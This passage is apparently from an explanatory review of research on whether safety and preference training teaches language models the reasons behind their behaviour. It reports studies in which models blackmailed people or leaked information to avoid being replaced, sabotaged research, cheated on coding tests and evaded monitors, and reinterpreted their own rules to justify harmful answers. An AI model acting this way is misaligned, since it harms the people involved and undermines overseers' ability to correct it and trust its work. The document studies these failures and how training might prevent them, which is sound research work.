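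Qi and colleagues think ordinary training data explain why the effect stays so shallow. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a low score. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Once an answer begins as a refusal, the rest is highly predictable, so the later tokens contribute little to the update.

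Later work has found that the depth of safety training depends on the method, so developers can avoid shallow training. Qi and colleagues extended the effect by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text at nearly every position, with a total effect about three times that of standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that the trained model differed greatly from the original throughout its responses to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts.

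Training that affects more than the opening of an answer makes a refusal more robust, but it doesn't show that the model refuses for the right reason. A model could refuse just because a request contains the word "bleach" and still keep refusing to the end of its answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Further training (fine-tuning) on harmless data, such as general instructions, can make a model refuse less often. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this effect to separate these possibilities. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models.

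At the last token of the request, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that had become notably more compliant, compared with 87% in the others. The more compliant a version had become, the more the separation tended to shrink.

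These models evidently still had the information that a request was harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer continues. Researchers can read these signs best by inserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

But a probe shows only what information is present, and Cao and colleagues stress that the model may not use it. To find out what a decision depends on, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the decision changes.

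*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested OLMo-3 on 42 pairs of matched requests by copying parts of the model's internal state from one request to the other. The copied parts came from a set of directions that represent moral content. As the copied portion grew, it increasingly influenced the model's judgments of right and wrong, but its influence on refusal stopped growing at the level of a single direction that represents harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

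The moral directions formed during pretraining, whereas the direction that controls refusal had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. Later training rotated the moral directions once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change them further. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the model stopped refusing, but its moral judgments hardly changed.

This is the most direct evidence here about what a refusal depends on, but the causal result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. In a smaller check on other models, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content, and the result for a Qwen model was unclear. Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral directions "comprehension", which is a generous term. A probe could read moral content from OLMo-3 with 100% accuracy after only 1,000 steps of pretraining, when the model had barely begun to learn, so the probe may have been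 picking up little more than vocabulary.

### Whether a small change means no understanding

The size of the change made by preference training shows how much training altered the model, not what the model already knew. If the model learned the idea of danger in pretraining, a very small change could be enough to make it refuse because a request is dangerous. The bypass and the first few tokens therefore don't show that preference training teaches a model to avoid certain outputs without understanding what is wrong with them.

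A model needs some representation of insults to recognise them or to help a moderator remove them, so the survival of toxic units doesn't show that it failed to learn the reasons for avoiding them either. Lee and colleagues' result matters more for security than for this question, because a capacity that training has only bypassed may come back.

Shallow training is evidence against the stronger claim that the model consistently acts on the information it has. If it refused because of danger, we would expect it to stop when it detected that its answer had become dangerous. Qi and colleagues' models often continued answering. They may have had a concept of harm (whether or not it amounts to meaning in the philosophers' sense) that affected the start of an answer much more than the rest.

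A model can also refuse based on a concept that is right but too narrow. If its refusals depend only on harm, it has a sound reason to refuse when someone asks how to make a toxic gas, because harm was the rater's reason too. It would be less reliable at refusing to help someone break a promise or betray a confidence when nobody is in obvious danger. A model like OLMo-3 might judge the act to be wrong when asked directly, and still help.

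## Training experiments that supply the reasons

If models learn the wrong lesson because a score leaves out the rater's reasons, training that includes the reasons should teach a better one. Some researchers have tested this by giving models written criticism of their output, mostly to make them better at particular tasks. Others have trained models on explanations of why some conduct is right or wrong, then tested them in situations the training didn't cover.

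### Learning from written critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, wanted a model to learn from critiques during training and then answer well without them, because users want a good answer the first time. The obvious approach is to reward the model for both its first answer and a second one written after it sees a critique. This taught the model to use critiques, but on most tasks its first answers were little or no better than those of a model trained on scores alone.

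One of their two solutions, self-distillation, trains the model to give the corrected answer straight away:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a critique, for instance pointing out an arithmetic error.
3. The model reads the critique and writes a revised answer.
4. A grader scores the revision, and the training system compares that score with the average for the model's first attempts.
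5. If the revision beats the average, the update makes the model more likely to write it when it sees only the original question.

GRPO would normally compare each revision with the other revisions, which fails when critiques work well. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group of eight will be correct 66% of the time. None then beats the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. If revisions are instead compared with the first attempts, and only 20% of those were correct, a correct revision beats the average by 0.8.

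The other solution, feedback modelling, adds a second task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model sees a question and its own answer, and learns to predict the critique word by word. This lets it learn from a written critique of a failed answer instead of only a score of zero. After training, the model can also criticise its own drafts, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did on its first attempts. The critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

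| Task | Before training | Scores only | Critiques, both attempts rewarded | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
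| Story writing (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Adding critiques to scores improved results much more on puzzles than on competition mathematics. Song and colleagues note that critiques helped most where the test resembled the training, which is a little disappointing if the hope is that reasons mainly help a model with new kinds of cases.

Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the critique mattered, not just the chance to try again. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so its critiques may have conveyed how to solve the problems as well as why the answers were wrong.

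Feedback in language can also help when it gives no reasons. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model on ordinary comparisons to rewrite the rejected answer as the preferred one. They then rewarded or penalised each of the policy's tokens according to whether it matched the rewrite. A small model trained this way to summarise dialogues wrote summaries averaging 149 tokens, compared with 162 after ordinary RLHF and 147 before either kind of training. GPT-4 also rated its summaries more highly. The comparisons included no explanations, so the benefit probably came from showing the policy where an answer went wrong rather than why.

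Both of Song and colleagues' methods still use a score alongside the critique. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method without scores, in which a model learns to write answers that fit given feedback, much as an image generator learns to draw pictures that fit a caption. However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. A model that gives up a correct answer in response to such a critique is being sycophantic.

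### Designing molecules with explanations

Explanations can speed up a search even if no model is trained. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model with fixed weights proposes a design, and an evaluator judges whether it is better than the best one so far and explains why. The language model then reads the best design and all the earlier feedback, and proposes another.

In one experiment, the designs were molecules meant to bind to a particular protein and to resemble usable drugs. The score was the binding strength predicted by a docking simulator, minus a penalty for being unlike a drug. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post about the work, compares two candidates for a protein that some heart drugs block. One scores 5.04, and the other, the existing drug metoprolol, scores 4.24. The detailed feedback shows that the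 first molecule binds less strongly than metoprolol because it lacks a chemical group (a basic amine) that would attach to the protein. It scores higher only because it is more drug-like. A chemist who read this feedback would try adding the missing group, but would have no reason to do so from the two scores alone.

Across six proteins, Feedback Descent's best molecules scored 9.91 on average, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method designed for this task. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls, the step that takes the most computation. But Feedback Descent also had a general-purpose language model, background information about each protein and comparisons with known compounds, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations alone helped.

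The researchers' controls are a better test. When the feedback was only whether each new molecule was an improvement, the average fell to 8.17. When they shuffled the explanations so that they described the wrong molecules, it fell to 7.81. Generating many molecules with no feedback and keeping the best gave 8.13, so wrong explanations were worse than no feedback. *SEISMO* (2026) similarly reports that explanatory feedback made another molecule-design system more efficient.

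These results show better learning, but they aren't evidence of better motives. A student who cares only about passing can use a teacher's corrections as well as one who cares about the subject, and a model aiming for its grader's approval could do the same. The docking simulator is also a proxy for how molecules actually bind. If it has a flaw, explanations of what raises its score may help a system find the flaw sooner.

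### Advice that carries over to new tasks

Performance on tasks a model wasn't trained on makes it easier to judge whether the model has learned something general. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same feedback model and rubrics. As a judge, the feedback model scored each answer from 1 to 10. As a coach, it wrote general advice based on the answer's strengths and faults. For a travel guide that called everything in Morocco "amazing", it advised using varied and specific descriptions.

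To train on the advice, the researchers gave it to a copy of the model and had the copy predict each next token of the policy's answer. They then trained the policy to make the same predictions without the advice. In some runs, the coach was the policy's own starting version, so the advice couldn't have come from a more knowledgeable model.

A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved more on a sample of its training prompts when trained with scores than with advice. On new prompts, it improved more with advice, which raised its average rating from 78.1 to 80.0, compared with 79.2 for scores. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of open-ended answers, its win rate against a reference model rose from 34.5% to 37.3% with scores and to 40.0% with advice.

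Ye and colleagues interpret the larger gain in training and the smaller one elsewhere as reward hacking. They may be right, but overfitting to the training prompts would produce the same pattern. The advantage of advice was also less consistent when GPT-4o gave the feedback. The model trained on advice still did better on four of five tests, but on AlpacaEval it won 37.4% of comparisons, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on scores.

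In experiments with a smaller model, the researchers also varied what the copy received. The table gives the copy's average rating on new prompts and its accuracy on IFEval, a separate test of following instructions.

| What the training used | Rating on new prompts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6% |
| One of ten ready-made pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5% |
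| The rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
| General advice drawn from the critique | 68.6 | 68.8% |

The rubric alone produced most of the improvement in ratings, although it contained no comment on the model's answer, so knowing the standard apparently mattered more here than knowing how a particular answer fell short. The full critique made the model worse at following instructions, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the copy starting to write like a critic. Choosing from ten pieces of advice conveys no more information than a score from 1 to 10, and it improved the ratings less.

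If the coach is biased toward long or flattering answers, it will recommend them, and the policy will learn to write them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves how the coach's advice reaches the policy, not the coach's judgment. A follow-up, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), trains the coach too, rewarding it on mathematics problems with known answers. The coach became better at advising on games and instruction following as well. But the coach then learns which explanations to give from a score, so a misleading explanation that happened to produce right answers would still earn a reward.

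### Principles drawn from raters' reasons

The critics and coaches in these experiments were language models or programs, but human raters can explain their choices too. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why their explanations matter. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asked the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one asked what the two nonsense words meant. The annotator preferred the longer reply. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that more detail is better, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

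Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such explanations into general principles, group the similar ones and keep those that best predicted the annotators' choices. They combined five of these with five drawn from what PRISM's participants said AI should value, making a list of ten. For comparison, they made a second list of ten inferred from the same annotators' choices without their explanations. Of 51 people shown both lists, 41 preferred the first for their own use.

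The researchers then trained a version of the open model Mistral-7B on each list and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The version trained on reasons and values made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other. The two versions scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and bias.

The raters' reasons may have contributed little to the safer answers. Only 2.5% of their explanations mentioned safety, compared with 10.7% of the PRISM statements, so much of the difference in safety probably came from the added values. Bell and colleagues point out that a principle a model already follows will rarely come up when people explain their choices between its answers. A list built only from raters' reasons could therefore leave out the most important prohibitions. People can also be wrong about why they chose something,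 as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. The last stage of training used DPO, so by then the principles had become a set of choices between answers.

### Examples that include ethical reasoning

The experiments in which models blackmailed people in simulated companies led Anthropic to change how it trains Claude. At the time of Claude 4, Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful and harmless mostly through RLHF on conversations, with no examples of Claude using tools as an agent. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the good behaviour Claude learned in conversation didn't reliably carry over to its work as an agent. We would expect this kind of failure if a model had learned which answers people approve of without learning the reason well enough to apply it elsewhere.

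The researchers first tried training on situations similar to the tests. They wrote scenarios, called honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't use the unethical option. Across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude itself, judged such situations poorly.

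The researchers then generated new transcripts with added instructions to think carefully, avoid deception and work within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The AI still declined the bait, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, where previously it had often just ignored the bait. Training on the best version of these transcripts reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%. The result was similar when they cut each set to 8,000 transcripts, so the quantity of data doesn't explain it.

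In their most efficient set, which contained no honeypots, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misaligned behaviour as much as a honeypot set of about 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. That was harder to achieve because the model had learned by advising other people in conversation and then had to act on its own, with tools, when its own goals were at stake.

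Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants it to have. The rate of misaligned behaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Claude had already been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the original responses, and they gave thoughtful advice, so some ethical reasoning was evidently not enough. The rewriting could also have changed the tone, the thoroughness or the advice itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, which is plausible, but their comparisons don't isolate the reasons. They could test this more directly by keeping the actions the same and swapping the reasoning between transcripts, as Lee, Boen and Finn did with explanations of molecules.

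The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories worked, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so learning to describe values was not quite the same as adopting them.

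Training on scores can make good behaviour carry over to new cases even without explanations, at least when the scores reward the right behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their ordinary harmlessness training, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, even though it never needed the tools. OpenAI reports in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) that rewarding beneficial behaviour in a single domain improved alignment in unrelated ones.

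### The same examples with different explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of whether an explanation changes what a model learns. The researchers wrote two documents explaining the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of a Llama model on machine-written texts discussing the first document, and another copy on texts discussing the second. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

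The copies learned different values from the same examples. The copy taught about affordability came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The one taught about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the texts alone, without the cheese conversations, had a weaker effect.

The cheese conversations were consistent with either value, and the researchers controlled which one each copy adopted. The copies were trained on identical examples of behaviour, so this is stronger evidence than the comparison of honeypot transcripts, although the experiment concerns learning from imitation rather than reward.

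The method also worked on the tests in which an agent can blackmail or leak information to avoid being replaced. Li and colleagues wrote guidance that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why the ends may not justify the means. Training on texts about this guidance, followed by example conversations, reduced misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on example conversations that included reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%. With much more data, however, these conversations alone worked as well in the second model, so the texts may matter less to a developer who can train on a lot of data.

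Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining a rule works better than spelling it out in more detail. They wrote three documents with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values behind them, and a third added more specific rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. Adding the values did more to prevent what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with values. In the other, it fell from 6% with bare rules to 2% with more detailed rules and 0% with values.

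### Rewards that contradict the explanation

In these experiments, later training never rewarded a model for doing the opposite of what it had been taught. Developers sometimes do this by accident, for example when a faulty software test gives full marks for cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies what happens in such cases.

They wrote three constitutions for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. Each contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reason for the rules. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from American interests. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

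The researchers taught each constitution using machine-written documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which a language model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The trained models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and the American company, and when asked why, they gave the motive from their own constitution.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests written in a particular style and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, up from 8%. The models trained on constitutions reached 60%, and by 120 steps they had reached about the same rate as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts limited the increase, but they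 still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

In the other experiment, the models worked on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on constitutions also learned to cheat. Rewarding them for following the constitution in separate conversations made no difference. On some tasks, monitoring models caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's.

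The motive made little difference in either experiment. Models with no stated motive, an assigned one or one based on American interests were about equally harmful. All three also tended to reason that their rules didn't apply. The models trained on constitutions did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One described a makeshift knife as "just a small weapon". The models could recite the rule and the reason for it but didn't act on either.

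Some effects of the constitution training persisted in situations unlike those where the researchers had rewarded rule-breaking. After learning to cheat at programming, the models trained on constitutions still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting expressions of gratitude. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, while the original model's rate of lying rose.

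### How far the results conflict

These findings mostly don't conflict, because the studies asked different questions. Li and colleagues asked how a model applies its training examples to new cases when nothing contradicts them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger asked whether an explanation still influences a model that is rewarded for ignoring it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmlessness. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

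The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why the first kind of success doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose a model breaks a rule 8% of the time, and a good explanation reduces this to 1%. If breaking the rule then earns 5 extra points and β is 1, the formula multiplies the odds of breaking it by exp(5), or about 148. The best policy would break the rule 93% of the time without the explanation and 60% with it. If breaking the rule earned 10 extra points, both figures would be above 99%. An explanation can change where training starts, and perhaps how quickly the model changes, but it doesn't change the reward.

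A real network could resist longer than this if the explanation stopped it from ever trying the forbidden action, since training reinforces only what a model does. The models in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments did try it, and they could discover unusually easily that breaking the rule was rewarded. Half of the training prompts in the first experiment used the style in which harmful answers were acceptable, and every programming task in the second allowed cheating. An ordinary training run with a few faulty tests would put much less pressure on a model to break the rule.

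The finding about motives is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' result on policy misuse, because both groups compared rules with and without a motive. But the motives were very different. Li and colleagues explained the reasoning behind each rule. Telling a model to avoid harm for the sake of America's reputation doesn't teach it what is wrong with harming people, and it could easily conclude that a harmful answer is acceptable if nobody traces it to an American company. The preference for America also often faded during later training, which would have left the other rules without their support. And gpt-oss-20b had already been trained on a great deal of text about why people should avoid harm, so it had reasons to draw on even when the constitution gave none.

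Khursheed and colleagues trained a single 20-billion-parameter model only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference between motives. Their experiments are good evidence that teaching a model a constitution doesn't make it safe to reward it for breaking the rules. But they never tested a motive that explains what the rules protect, so their results are only weak evidence that reasons don't matter. The obvious next experiment would use a constitution that explains how breaking the rules harms people, and vary how often training rewards breaking them.

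Other studies suggest that the benefits of this training can be fragile even when models are not rewarded for breaking rules. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe mixed evidence on whether the benefits last through later training. One study they summarise found that the effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason. Khursheed and colleagues report that Baines's team found a small proportion of conflicting examples could erase the effects. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that training on documents improved behaviour on most of its alignment tests, that training on example answers improved it on all of them, and that combining the two often worked best.

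Developers could also directly train models to make their stated rules and their behaviour agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model write down the rules it uses for handling sensitive requests, then rewards agreement between those rules and its behaviour. The reward can train the model either to describe its refusals more accurately or to follow its stated rules. Both versions worked, and the second didn't make the model refuse too much. A model that accurately reported a bad rule would also be consistent, so developers would still have to judge the rule itself. But a model trained this way might be less likely to state a rule against harm and then argue that a small weapon doesn't count.
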